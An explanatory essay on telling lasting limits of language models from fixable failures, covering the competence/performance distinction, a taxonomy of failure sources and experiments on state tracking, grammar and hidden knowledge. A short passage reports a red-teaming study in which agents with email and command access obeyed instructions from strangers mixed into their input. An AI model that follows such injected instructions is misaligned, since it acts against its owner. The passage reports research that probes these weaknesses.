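# Competence and performance in AI failures: which failures mark a lasting limit and which can be fixed

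## The distinction between competence and performance

In linguistics and cognitive science, *competence* is an ability of a person, animal or machine, and *performance* is what they do on a particular occasion. Performance is often worse or better than competence would suggest. A fluent speaker garbles a sentence when tired, and a schoolchild who copies from her neighbour hands in correct sums that she could not have done. Linguists drew the distinction in the 1960s. Psychologists adopted it for research on infants and animals, and more recently philosophers and computer scientists have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

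The distinction between competence and performance matters to anyone deciding how far to rely on an AI system. Some failures disappear with the next model, while others last for years. If a failure comes from the way someone ran the test, a better test will remove it. If the system lacks the ability, it may need more training or a different design. A wrong answer alone is seldom enough to tell which is the cause.

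### Chomsky's nested sentences

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (1965) took linguistic theory to be about an ideal speaker-listener, who knows the language perfectly and whose speech is never disrupted by limited memory, distraction or slips. He argued that a speaker's knowledge of the language is only one of several things that shape what the speaker says, and that linguists have to set the others aside to describe that knowledge.

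Sentences with clauses inside clauses show why one might distinguish competence from performance. In English, a speaker can put a clause after a noun to say which thing the noun refers to, so "The dog barked" can become "The dog that the cat scratched barked". The new clause has its own noun, so applying the rule again gives "The dog that the cat that the boy fed scratched barked". Most people cannot follow this sentence, although the second step is the same as the first. On reaching "the boy", a listener has to remember three nouns that still need verbs, and the verbs then come in reverse order (the boy fed, the cat scratched, the dog barked).

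Miller and Chomsky (1963), in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, attributed the difficulty to limited memory. They compared knowledge of a language with knowledge of arithmetic, which is also more than the answers a person happens to give. Someone who knows how to multiply will almost certainly fail to multiply two ten-digit numbers in her head, but will manage with pencil and paper. Similarly, a reader with time to pair off the nouns and verbs in the sentence about the dog can work out who did what. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, contrasts such cases with an English speaker who hears a sentence in Mandarin. Pencil and paper would not help this listener, because she doesn't know the language.

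Linguists still argue about how wide the gap between competence and performance is. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière (2024) points out that Chomsky's school considers it very wide, while supporters of a number of rival theories agree that memory and attention interfere with speech but think the underlying knowledge is close enough to ordinary use to be learned from examples. The weaker claim that memory and attention interfere with speech is enough to explain the nested sentences.

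### Infants, a chimpanzee and fair tests

Babies drop their favourite toys with no apparent concern about where the toys will go. This could mean that they don't expect unsupported things to fall, or only that they have poor control of their hands, so psychologists looked for a test that needs no hands. They showed infants of about four and a half months scenes in which an object either rested on a surface or floated with nothing under it, and measured how long the infants looked. The infants looked longer at the floating object. Firestone takes this to mean that they knew about gravity all along, which is perhaps more than looking times can show. But the infants did tell the two scenes apart, and they looked longer at the one that should surprise them if they expected things to fall.

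The chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky is an example of the opposite result. Chimpanzees who grow up among English speakers do not begin to talk, but this may just be because their vocal tracts are wrong for English sounds. A research project therefore placed Nim with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of human children with the same experience, and he never acquired the syntax, the rules by which signers embed one phrase in another. Since the failure remained after the vocal obstacle was removed, it became safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability.

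Success under better conditions shows that the ability was already there, provided the new conditions did not supply it. Failure under better conditions rules out only one other explanation. Nim, a chimpanzee taught sign language, may have lacked the ability to learn more or may have been taught badly. Each further test that removes an obstacle and still ends in failure makes a missing ability more likely, but doesn't prove it.

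There are two mistakes to avoid when judging ability from a test score. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf illustrate them with two students: one cheats and passes, the other knows the material but fails out of anxiety. An examiner who trusts the marks will wrongly conclude that the first student knows the material and that the second doesn't. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who test language models guard almost entirely against the first mistake. These researchers check good scores for leaked test questions and shortcuts, but they tend to treat a bad score as plain evidence that the model lacks the ability, even where an *auxiliary factor* may have lowered the score. An auxiliary factor is something outside the ability under test, such as a confusing question format or a tight limit on answer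 length.

People also excuse their own errors as the result of a bad day but attribute a machine's errors to its nature. Firestone warns that this leads them to compare a human at her best with a machine under poor conditions. He recommends the approach psychologists already take with infants, which is to equalise the constraints on both sides, or give a reason to think they do not matter, before drawing deep conclusions from a difference.

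Sometimes this means giving a machine human limits. Image-recognition programs can change their answer completely after changes to a picture too slight for a person to notice, and many researchers took this as a sign that the programs process images completely differently from people. But a program receives the exact value of every pixel, while a person sees the screen through an imperfect eye. In an experiment that Firestone discusses, Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several programs and searched for alterations that would still fool them. The altered cats that the programs mistook for dogs had doglike features, and people who saw the pictures only briefly also took them for dogs.

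Researchers can also test people under a machine's constraints. Programs that must choose from a fixed list of labels will label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", which no person would do unprompted. When Zhou and Firestone asked people to label the same patterns by choosing among labels from the programs' list, they agreed with the programs more often than expected by chance.

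In other cases people and programs each need their own version of the task. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph that shows the cockpit and a wheel, but fail abruptly when the patch shrinks any further. Programs got worse only gradually on the same patches, which came from experiments on people, and this seemed to reveal a different kind of vision. When Funke and colleagues instead derived patches from the programs' own responses, the programs' accuracy fell as sharply as people's.

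Agreement above chance is a modest finding, and Firestone does not expect every strange machine error to be explained away like this. He thinks that one failure of image programs, at judging whether two shapes are the same, reflects a real gap. His claim is that researchers should compare humans and machines fairly before they draw conclusions about the machine's nature.

### A definition that fits machines

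Chomsky and Firestone both describe competence as knowledge, but one can doubt that a program knows anything. Millière and Rathkopf avoid this doubt by leaving knowledge out of their definitions. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Neither definition requires understanding, consciousness or any resemblance to how humans do the task.

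Competence requires a general capacity. A program that looks up sums in a table of memorised answers is not competent at addition, because it cannot answer a sum outside the table. A network that has learned a procedure for adding any two numbers is competent, even if no human adds that way.

The definition must also specify a time. Competence is what a system could do *given its present internal state*. A newborn can learn Finnish but is not yet competent in it. Similarly, a network that could learn a task with further training is not yet competent at that task.

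The weak point in the definition is "ideal conditions", because almost any system will pass a test with enough help. Millière himself doubts that the distinction carries over neatly to language models. Human lapses mostly come from temporary causes, such as tiredness, that an experimenter can control, and a badly posed question to a model is not quite the same. He sees a closer parallel when a model's internal activity can represent the right grammatical feature but the output does not reflect it, or when several mechanisms inside the model compete to determine the answer. This difference may matter to linguists, but the looser definition seems good enough for judging whether a failure will last, because it covers what the system could do as it stands.

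### How a language model works

A language model works on *tokens*, chunks of text that are often shorter than a word. Common words are usually one token each, while rarer words are split into several. For example, one widely used scheme keeps "beautiful" whole but splits the Dutch city name "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den" (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The model turns each token into a list of numbers and computes with those.

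The *architecture* is the fixed design of the network's layers and the connections between them. Almost all modern language models use the transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017. In each layer, an attention step lets every position in the text use information from the positions before it, so the numbers for "bank" are different after "river" than after "money". A smaller network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

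A *forward pass* is one such run, from the input to a single output token. To produce a sentence, the software picks a token from the list, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

What the layers compute depends on the *weights*, the numbers inside the network. Engineers choose the architecture, but nobody chooses the weights by hand: they start out random, and training sets them. The *training objective* is the quantity that training improves. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, this is the accuracy of predicting the next token over a huge body of text, often trillions of tokens. In symbols, training adjusts the weights Θ so as to raise

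L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁ ; Θ),

where uᵢ is the token at position i and k is the number of earlier tokens that the model can use. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about −0.7 to the sum (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.01 it adds about −4.6, so a confident miss costs a lot. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, grammar or arithmetic. Pretraining improves a model at these only so far as they help to predict text.

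*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Pretraining a large commercial model may take months, while fine-tuning for a narrow task may take minutes or hours. Developers also train models on people's preferences between answers, and on mathematics and programming problems where a program checks the result and returns a reward. All of this training changes the model's weights but not its architecture.

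A model's weights don't change after training stops. A user's question, or prompt, changes only the input, and the model retains nothing between calls. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the software around the model, the *harness*, includes the earlier messages in each new input. The harness can also connect the model to tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code.

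The number of layers is fixed too, so a single forward pass offers the same limited number of successive steps for a hard question as for an easy one. A *chain of thought* eases this limit because the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and each step becomes input for later passes. In 2022 Wei and colleagues put worked examples of such steps into the prompt, and accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems, rose from 16% to 47%, as van Duijn and colleagues report. The same weights produced both scores, so the lower one underestimated what the model could do. Improvements from fine-tuning are harder to interpret because fine-tuning changes the weights, so a better score may come from a new ability or from one the model already had but didn't show.

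### The overloaded bridge

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave a general reason to study failures in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). A system that is well adapted to its task behaves as the task requires, so an observer can learn about the task from its behaviour but very little about what is inside the system. Simon's example was a bridge, which in normal use is just a level surface that carries traffic, and a steel one serves drivers as well as a concrete one. When the load becomes too great, the materials begin to matter, and an engineer can learn what the bridge is made of from how it gives way.

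Mistakes can distinguish minds and programs that give the same correct answers. A pocket calculator, a child who carries digits and a program with a table of memorised sums all give 42 for 17 + 25. With longer numbers, the child forgets a carry, the table has no entry and the calculator runs out of digits on its display.

A language model's wrong answer may look much the same whether the fault lies in the prompt, in the weights that this particular training produced, or in an architecture for which no weights would have worked. The first fault calls for another test, the second for more training, and the third for a different architecture.

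## Five sources of a model's failure

A model can lack a competence without its architecture being the cause. An untrained network, for example, cannot add two numbers, but nothing in its architecture stops it from learning to.

It is more useful to ask what would have to change for the system to succeed. There are five possible answers, and each points to a different source of failure.

| Source of failure | What cannot do the task | Change that removes the failure |
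|---|---|---|
| Elicitation failure | The present weights under the present test conditions | A different prompt, answer format or time limit |
| Training gap | The present weights under any reasonable test conditions | Training the same architecture by a known method |
| Learnability limit | Any weights that known training finds at a feasible cost | A new training method |
| Expressivity limit | Any weights at all, within a stated number of layers and steps | More layers, more steps or another architecture |
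| Information limit | Any system that has only this input and these training data | The missing information |

Failures lower in the table persist through broader changes, first to the test conditions, then to the weights that training can reach, then to all possible weights, and then to the architecture. The diagnosis is the first row whose change is enough to fix the failure.

The rows also require different kinds of evidence. One success with a fairer prompt can establish an elicitation failure, and one successful training run shows that known training is enough. A learnability limit is always provisional because it depends on which training methods people know. An expressivity limit requires a mathematical proof, since nobody can try every possible setting of the weights. Comparing the information the task requires with the information available to the system is enough to establish an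 information limit.

### Five cups and forty swaps

A street performer hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps two cups at a time, forty times. A language model gets the puzzle as text: "The ball is under the cup in place 2. Swap the cups in places 2 and 4. Swap the cups in places 1 and 3", and so on. In principle this is easy, because the solver only has to keep track of the ball's place, which changes from 2 to 4 in the first swap and stays the same in the second. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) treats tracking five shuffled objects as the formal version of this game. Researchers like this task because many others, such as evaluating a logical expression, reduce to it.

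*Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) tests neural networks on a shell game. The networks are shown the ball's place only at the start. They train on up to 16 swaps and are tested on up to 32. A blind guess is right 20% of the time, so a single answer shows little. The paper also uses a second baseline, a guess based on the starting place and the number of swaps. Each swap exchanges two neighbours, so after a few swaps the ball is probably still near its starting place, and a network could beat 20% without following a single swap.

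Suppose a language model does no better than guessing on puzzles that involve tracking a ball through forty swaps. The tester may have demanded an immediate answer. If the same model succeeds when allowed to write down the ball's position after each swap, its weights were good enough, and the original failure was an elicitation failure.

A model may also fail, with or without written steps, because it never trained on puzzles of this kind. This is a training gap, and there is good evidence that training can close it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. After each shuffle, the models had to give the order of all the objects without writing out intermediate steps. They learned to do this almost perfectly for sequences up to roughly the length they had trained on.

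A third possibility is a shortcut that works only for short sequences. Li and colleagues found signs of two methods inside their trained models. In one, the network merges neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then repeatedly merges the results in pairs. Forty swaps become 20, then 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1, which gives the final position of every cup. In the other, the network first computes whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. Five objects can be arranged in 120 orders, and an odd number of swaps can produce only 60 of them, so this step halves the possibilities. The network then chooses among the remaining orders by a more brittle procedure. Two training runs could end with different methods even when they differed only in the order of the examples.

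With either method, accuracy fell steeply beyond a certain length, and the models that used the odd-or-even count generally did worse on long sequences. A model trained only on 20 swaps might fail at 40. If training on longer examples fixes this, the failure was another training gap. It is a learnability limit only if weights that handle 40 swaps exist and known training methods consistently fail to find them. The experiments are evidence against such a limit here, because the researchers could influence which method a network learned. Networks that started from random weights always learned the pairwise method for three objects after some preliminary training on artificial documents.

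The sequence may also be too long for one forward pass. With the pairwise method, doubling the number of swaps requires one more round of merging, but the number of layers is fixed. If each layer does one round, four layers are enough for 16 swaps and six for 64, so a four-layer network that works this way must fail at 40. Another method might need fewer layers, but if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fixed number of layers is enough for every length.

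Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, tested this by looking for the fewest layers that reached 90% accuracy at each sequence length. Their theory predicts that transformers need more layers as the sequences grow. A recurrent network, which reads the shuffles in order and updates a stored state, learned the task with one layer for sequences of any length. Merrill and colleagues concede that a transformer with a fixed number of layers might still be able to do the task but that training might fail to find the solution, which would make the limit one of learnability. At forty swaps, an expressivity limit is plausible only for a very shallow network, since the small models in Li and colleagues' study handled about 100.

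Finally, the text may describe only 39 of the 40 swaps. There are 10 ways to pick two cups out of five, and 4 of them involve the cup with the ball. If the missing swap was random, there is a 60% chance that it did not move the ball. A system that ignores the gap will therefore be right 60% of the time at best, and no system can do better, even with more layers or more training.

### Written steps change the verdict

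Suppose that a four-layer network has to answer at once and fails to track the ball through forty swaps. This may well be an expressivity limit of a single forward pass. If the network can write down the ball's place after each swap, each pass has to apply only one swap to the latest place, which a shallow network can learn to do. The limit then no longer applies, even if the weights are the same. A tester who forbids writing and concludes that the network "can't track the ball" has mistaken an elicitation failure for a deeper limit.

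"With written steps" can describe several formats. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) compares several ways of writing the steps for tracking five objects through a series of swaps. In one format the model writes out the full arrangement after every swap, and in another it writes only what changed. The paper also includes a harder version of the puzzle, in which each swap has a 90% chance of repeating the one before. A person copying out such a list would easily lose her place, and a model might too. Written steps spare the network a long calculation in a single pass, but it still has to find the next swap in the text.

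A verdict therefore has to name the system it is about, as in "this model, with its present weights, answering in one token and without tools, cannot follow more than 16 swaps". *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) requires even more detail for claims about reliability in use. It ties them to a deployment with eight fixed features, including the mix of tasks, the sources the model may consult, the standard for an acceptable answer and the period of time. If one of these changes enough, a new set of failures may become possible. In the paper's example of legal review, a system that checks contracts from one jurisdiction is in a different deployment once the contracts come from several.

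### Tokenizers, objectives and tools

Some changes, such as a new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), are hard to place in the table. Developers usually choose the tokenizer's scheme before training starts. If someone types the swaps as an unbroken string of digits, the tokenizer may turn "241" into one token, and the model then needs to have learned which digits that token contains.

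If architecture means the layers and their connections, the tokenizer is not part of it. But the weights depend on the tokenizer, since a new one would give the model different units of text and its developer would have to train it again. It seems best to name the tokenizer as a separate part of the system and then apply the usual tests. If the model succeeds when the digits are separated by spaces, the problem was an elicitation failure. If it succeeds after further training with the same tokenizer, the problem was a training gap.

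A tokenizer that preserves the text does not create an information limit, because anyone with the list of tokens can recover the spelling. It probably doesn't create an expressivity limit either, since the list is finite and a large enough network could memorise the digits in every token. If ordinary training repeatedly fails to teach a model these digits, the tokenizer has made the task hard to learn. The same reasoning applies to the letters in a word.

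A new training objective is easier to classify. It changes the trained weights but not the architecture, so it counts as a fix for a training gap. But people who say that "next-word prediction cannot produce this ability" are holding the objective fixed, and they may be right about models trained only on that objective.

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) shows how much learning can depend on the training signal. Its version of the shuffling puzzle is a record of a running program, which occasionally reveals the current state and which the network learns to continue token by token. Transformers learned the task when these reveals were frequent, but their accuracy dropped as the reveals grew further apart. When the network had to follow complete rearrangements, any gap between reveals made it fail. So transformers can learn the puzzle from text that states the answer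 after every step, and a developer can easily generate such text. On text that seldom states the answer, the same architecture runs into what looks like a learnability limit. One type of recurrent network learned the task reliably in the same experiments, so this apparent limit does not apply to every network.

A model with a code interpreter can solve the cup puzzle by writing a few lines of code that store five places, carry out the swaps and print the result. Together, the model and the interpreter can clearly follow the ball, but the model translates the puzzle into code and the interpreter does the tracking. Whether the tool is a fair aid therefore depends on which ability the tester wants to measure.

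Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute in which this mattered. Webb and colleagues had found that language models match or beat the average person at letter-string analogies, such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet, found that the scores fell, and concluded that the models have no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models do badly without a code interpreter. If the interpreter restores the scores, it has removed an obstacle to reasoning by analogy. But the result isn't evidence that the models can count, because the interpreter did the counting.

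This may not matter to an engineer. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that one interpreter can remove errors in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting and dates. But the product's better scores cannot show whether the model has learned to do any of these things without the interpreter.

### Can a network know more than it shows?

The first row of the table applies only if a network can have an ability and fail to use it, which some linguists in Chomsky's tradition deny. A nested sentence can overload a person's memory and leave their grammar intact, but these linguists argue that a language model has no grammar apart from its memory and attention. In their view, the output directly reflects the model's knowledge, so a wrong output means the knowledge is wrong. They point out that people often work out a difficult sentence when they get more time, whereas GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, failed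 on a doubly nested sentence and failed again when the user told it to think longer.

That test is weaker than it looks, because telling a model to think longer does not by itself give it more computation. GPT-3.5 apologised and repeated that the sentence made no sense, without analysing it step by step. For a fair comparison with the person who gets more time, the model would have to do more computation before it answers.

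Millière and Rathkopf give an example of a network doing this. Geiping and colleagues built a language model that can run some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a word. One test sentence was about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars "because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The weights and the sentence stayed the same, and the model wrote no intermediate steps. A tester who allowed only a few repetitions would have underestimated the model.

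Millière and Rathkopf argue that auxiliary factors do not require separate mental faculties. Any explanation of how a mechanism works picks out some causes and assumes that nothing else interferes. When something else does interfere, performance can drop even though the mechanism is intact. Nanda and colleagues observed this in a transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 is 2. The network had already formed a general procedure, but memorised answers interfered with it on new sums until further training removed them.

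This last case answers the objection but is hard to place in the table. The network's weights already contained the right procedure, which suggests an elicitation failure. But there may have been no prompt that would have stopped the interference, and training fixed it. If we classify failures by what has to change to fix them, this was a training gap, even though the network had less left to learn than its score suggested.

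The philosopher Gabe Dupre makes a different argument, though he is sometimes cited in support of the same objection. In *(What) Can Deep Learning Contribute to Theoretical Linguistics?*, Dupre (2021) says he thinks networks can teach linguists very little about people, because human speech may differ systematically from the underlying grammar, and networks train only on the speech. For instance, many linguists hold that the underlying structure of "The team that the millionaire bought lost" contains "the team" twice, once as the team that lost and once as the thing that the millionaire bought. Speakers pronounce it only once, so no text shows the second copy. A network could learn to produce such sentences perfectly using different machinery. Dupre compares people and networks to two bushes clipped into the same elephant shape, with different branches inside.

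Dupre's conclusion depends on the mainstream generative view of grammar, which he admits is controversial. Millière adds that this view rests partly on the claim that nobody could learn a language from examples alone, which the success of language models challenges. But even if Dupre is right, a network with abilities unlike ours can still fail to show them.

### "Fundamental" and "contingent"

Two publications from 2026 classify failures by depth, and both use the term "fundamental". *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), which surveys reasoning errors from several hundred studies, applies the term to failures that are usually intrinsic to the architecture and appear across many tasks.

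Yet the causes they list go well beyond architecture. They attribute weak working memory and similar failures to how attention spreads over a complex input, to the next-token objective, and to learning from text without any experience of the physical world. They attribute biases to slanted training data, the preferences of human raters, and the transformer's restriction that each position can draw only on earlier text. The remedies include better prompts, fine-tuning and new architectures.

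A failure that a better prompt removes is an elicitation failure, and one that fine-tuning or cleaner data removes is a training gap. If text lacks something that only physical experience could teach, there is an information limit. The rule about earlier text is part of the architecture, but it creates only a tendency, which training may be able to offset. Song and colleagues note that biases often return when the context shifts, which might indicate a learnability limit. Their label seems to track how widespread a failure is at least as much as where it comes from. They have no "contingent" class, and their other two labels cover failures confined to particular fields and answers that change when the question changes slightly.

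*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "fundamental" from "contingent" failures. It studied agents, which are language models whose harness gives them email, files and the ability to run commands. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make these agents fail. Better engineering can probably fix contingent failures, while fundamental ones may require "architectural rethinking". Architecture here means the design of the whole agent, so the distinction applies to the model and its harness together.

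"Contingent" in this sense covers faults in the harness, such as the lack of a private workspace, where the model's weights may be adequate. A training gap could fall under either label, because it is unclear whether retraining the model counts as better engineering. "Fundamental" also covers more than one source of failure. One of the paper's examples is that an agent receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's text as tokens in the same input, and cannot reliably tell which to obey. If nothing in the input proves who wrote what, this is an information limit. If the input carries reliable marks of authorship and the agent still obeys strangers, the cause might be a training gap or a learnability limit. Two weeks of trials can show that agents fail in this way, but not that every possible set of weights would.

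Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is blurred and that one problem can be partly contingent and partly fundamental. They note that an engineer can give an agent a private workspace, but the agent may still fail to recognise when other people can see what it writes there.

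## Models that know more than their answers show

To show that a test hid a model's ability, a researcher has to keep the weights fixed, change one condition and see whether the score rises. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that might be worth changing.

A model can have the ability a question is meant to test and still fail because of an extra task demand, which means the question also tests a second ability. It can also fail because it has too little computation while answering. Models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 write long chains of thought, and the tester can limit the number of tokens in them. When Muennighoff and colleagues raised this limit for a model of this kind, its scores on hard mathematics and science questions went up.

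The third factor is interference between mechanisms, as when a bilingual child looks for a word in one language and the word from the other gets in the way. In Nanda and colleagues' network, for example, memorised sums spoiled a working procedure for modular addition. Zhong and colleagues found that even fully trained networks can run several such procedures at once, and a rough one may disturb an exact one.

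A tester can reword a question or allow more computation without knowing how the network works inside, but usually has to look inside it to establish interference.

### Two ways to test a model's grammar

A researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned that "every child" takes a singular verb can ask it. She can also compare the probabilities it assigns to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Hu and Levy (2023) compared these two methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*.

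The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Both sentences start with "Every child", so those factors cancel:

P(Every child has studied) / P(Every child have studied) = [P(has | Every child) / P(have | Every child)] × [P(studied | Every child has) / P(studied | Every child have)]

If "has" is 50 times as probable as "have" after "Every child", and "studied" is about equally probable after either, then the sentence with "has" is about 50 times as probable as the one with "have". The model passes if the sentence with "has" is more probable.

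In the prompted version, the model reads both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and a question about which is the better English sentence. It passes if it gives the right number a higher probability than the wrong one. Hu and Levy presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always favoured "1" would score 50%. To pass, a model has to know the rule about verbs, interpret the question, and connect its judgement to a label.

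Hu and Levy tested six models, three Flan-T5 models from Google and three GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 models from OpenAI, on 735 pairs of sentences. The models' probabilities nearly always gave better accuracy than their answers to prompts. Prompts worked better when they showed both sentences together than when they asked a yes-or-no question about one sentence, at least for models that beat chance. Hu and Levy also tried other tasks, such as choosing between "arrow" and "interview" to complete "The archer released the". In general, the less a question resembled next-word prediction, the less a model's answers agreed with its own probabilities.

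Hu and Levy suggest treating the sentence probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. But in a small trial in Mandarin, one GPT-3.5 model gave the right sentence the higher probability about 60% of the time and chose it about 80% of the time when prompted. Their explanation is that the model was built mainly for English and that the Chinese text of the prompt helped it. If so, a sentence without context also imposes a demand on the model. It seems safer to treat both scores as evidence about competence than to define competence as one of them.

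### Smaller models lose more

Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word. Psychologists have long suspected that a task's extra demands hide more of younger children's ability than of older children's. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same pattern in 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

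They gave each model an easier and a harder version of four tasks. For word prediction and grammar, the easier version read off probabilities and the harder one asked a question. For number puzzles that require analogies and for trick questions, the easier version compared the probabilities of given answers and the harder one made the model write its own. For the three tasks scored as right or wrong, Hu and Frank measured the "demand gap" in log odds:

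gap = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)],

where p₁ is the accuracy on the easier version and p₂ on the harder one. A model that scores 80% and 60% has a gap of ln 4 − ln 1.5, or about 0.98. For word prediction they used the difference in the log probability of the correct word.

The gap tended to shrink as models grew, an effect that was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and word prediction, but not for the trick questions. The Pythia models showed little change with size on several tasks, perhaps because they had trained on much less text. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-weight model at ten points during its training. It improved at choosing the right analogy before it improved at writing it out.

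When a failure disappears in a larger model, the smaller model may already have had the ability, and the larger one may only be better at handling the question. A developer who tests only with prompts could easily conclude that the ability appeared later than it did.

Removing a demand from a test can also make a model look more able than it is, if the easier test no longer requires the ability. One trick question says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat, then asks for the price of the coat. Many people say $3, but the right answer is $1.50. In the easier version, Hu and Frank counted a model as correct if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one. On questions like this, small models slightly favoured the right answer over the tempting one but gave much more probability to other wrong answers, so passing the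 easier version is little evidence that they could solve the problem.

Comparisons with people need the same care. Dentella and colleagues asked several models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct, and concluded that the models could not tell and were biased towards answering yes. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested. Judged by the probabilities they assigned to the two sentences, the models had perfect or near-perfect scores on every construction except clauses nested inside other clauses. People also did badly on those, with 47.1% correct.

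Hu and colleagues then reran the prompts with the exact wording that people had seen, which asked for one of two letters as the answer. With these fairer instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 now scored higher than people. Two older OpenAI models stayed near chance, although the probabilities they gave to the sentences tracked which ones people accepted. The older models seemed to show what they knew only when they weren't asked a question.

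Some of the apparent errors may have come from the answer key. It marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the human participants accepted it. It also marked "themselves" as wrong when it referred to a single person, though many speakers use it that way.

### Nested clauses, with and without practice

Comparing probabilities does not remove every unfair demand. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are red". At each verb, they compared the probabilities the models gave to the singular and plural forms. The models made almost no errors on the inner verb, "holds".

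Lakretz and colleagues then added three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". With this pattern of a singular noun between two plural ones, the models favoured the wrong form, "hold", more than half the time. That is worse than chance, so they must have been following some misleading cue, possibly the plural nouns on either side. The models still did better than chance on the outer verb, "are", which is further from its noun. People in an earlier experiment in Italian also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they stayed above chance.

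However, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw only the test sentences. Lampinen therefore put a few worked examples in the models' prompts. Millière and Rathkopf report that the models in his study then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been tested on.

Lampinen's result undermines the claim that language models in general lack this ability, though GPT-2 may still have been too small or poorly trained to have it. The examples may also have taught the models the task, even though they did not change the weights. Training may have taught the human participants the task too, so a fair comparison would give practice to both the humans and the models, or to neither.

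### Is counting part of reasoning by analogy?

The dispute over letter-string analogies is harder to settle. The models scored lower when the alphabet was scrambled. Lewis and Mitchell attributed this to weak analogical reasoning, while Webb and colleagues attributed it to the need to count positions.

To solve "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", a solver has to notice that the last letter moves forward two places, then apply the same move to O to get Q. The second step is easy in the ordinary alphabet because the order is familiar. In a scrambled alphabet, the solver has to find O in an unfamiliar list and count two places forward. People have to do this too, but Millière and Rathkopf point out that people can look back at the list, so this step may take them little effort.

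Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking which parts of a system explain its successes. If a failure comes from some other part, the demand that caused it is auxiliary for that system, even if people find it trivial. By this standard, counting is probably an auxiliary demand, since a model could find the relation in the first pair of strings and still lose its place in the list. But anyone who accepts this defence should also accept a narrower claim about the model, that it may be able to recognise an analogy but cannot reliably apply one to an unfamiliar order.

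A control question would help separate the two explanations. The tester could give the model the scrambled alphabet and ask only which letter comes two places after O. If the model fails, its errors on the analogies are weak evidence about analogical reasoning. If it passes and still gets the analogies wrong, counting cannot be the whole explanation.

### Correct answers inside the network

Sometimes a model gives wrong answers in every version of a test, but its internal activity still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Researchers look for this with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the numbers a network computes in its layers. They train the probe on examples labelled, for instance, as correct or incorrect answers, and then test it on new ones. In 2024, Orgad and colleagues used probes to help pick out better answers. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues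 considered the earlier evidence only a hint that models hold hidden knowledge, and proposed a stricter test.

They define knowledge by how well a score ranks possible answers. For each question,

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer).

Suppose the candidate answers for the location of the Empire State Building are "NYC", "New York City" and three wrong cities. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs, and a score that ranks the correct answer higher in five of them has K = 5/6. A model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its internal activity has a clearly higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities.

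Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions about who a person is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which record label a musician is on. They drew 1,000 answers per question from each of three open models. Their external scores were the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer true. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than the K of the best external score, with a gap of 57% for Google's Gemma but only 14% for Meta's Llama.

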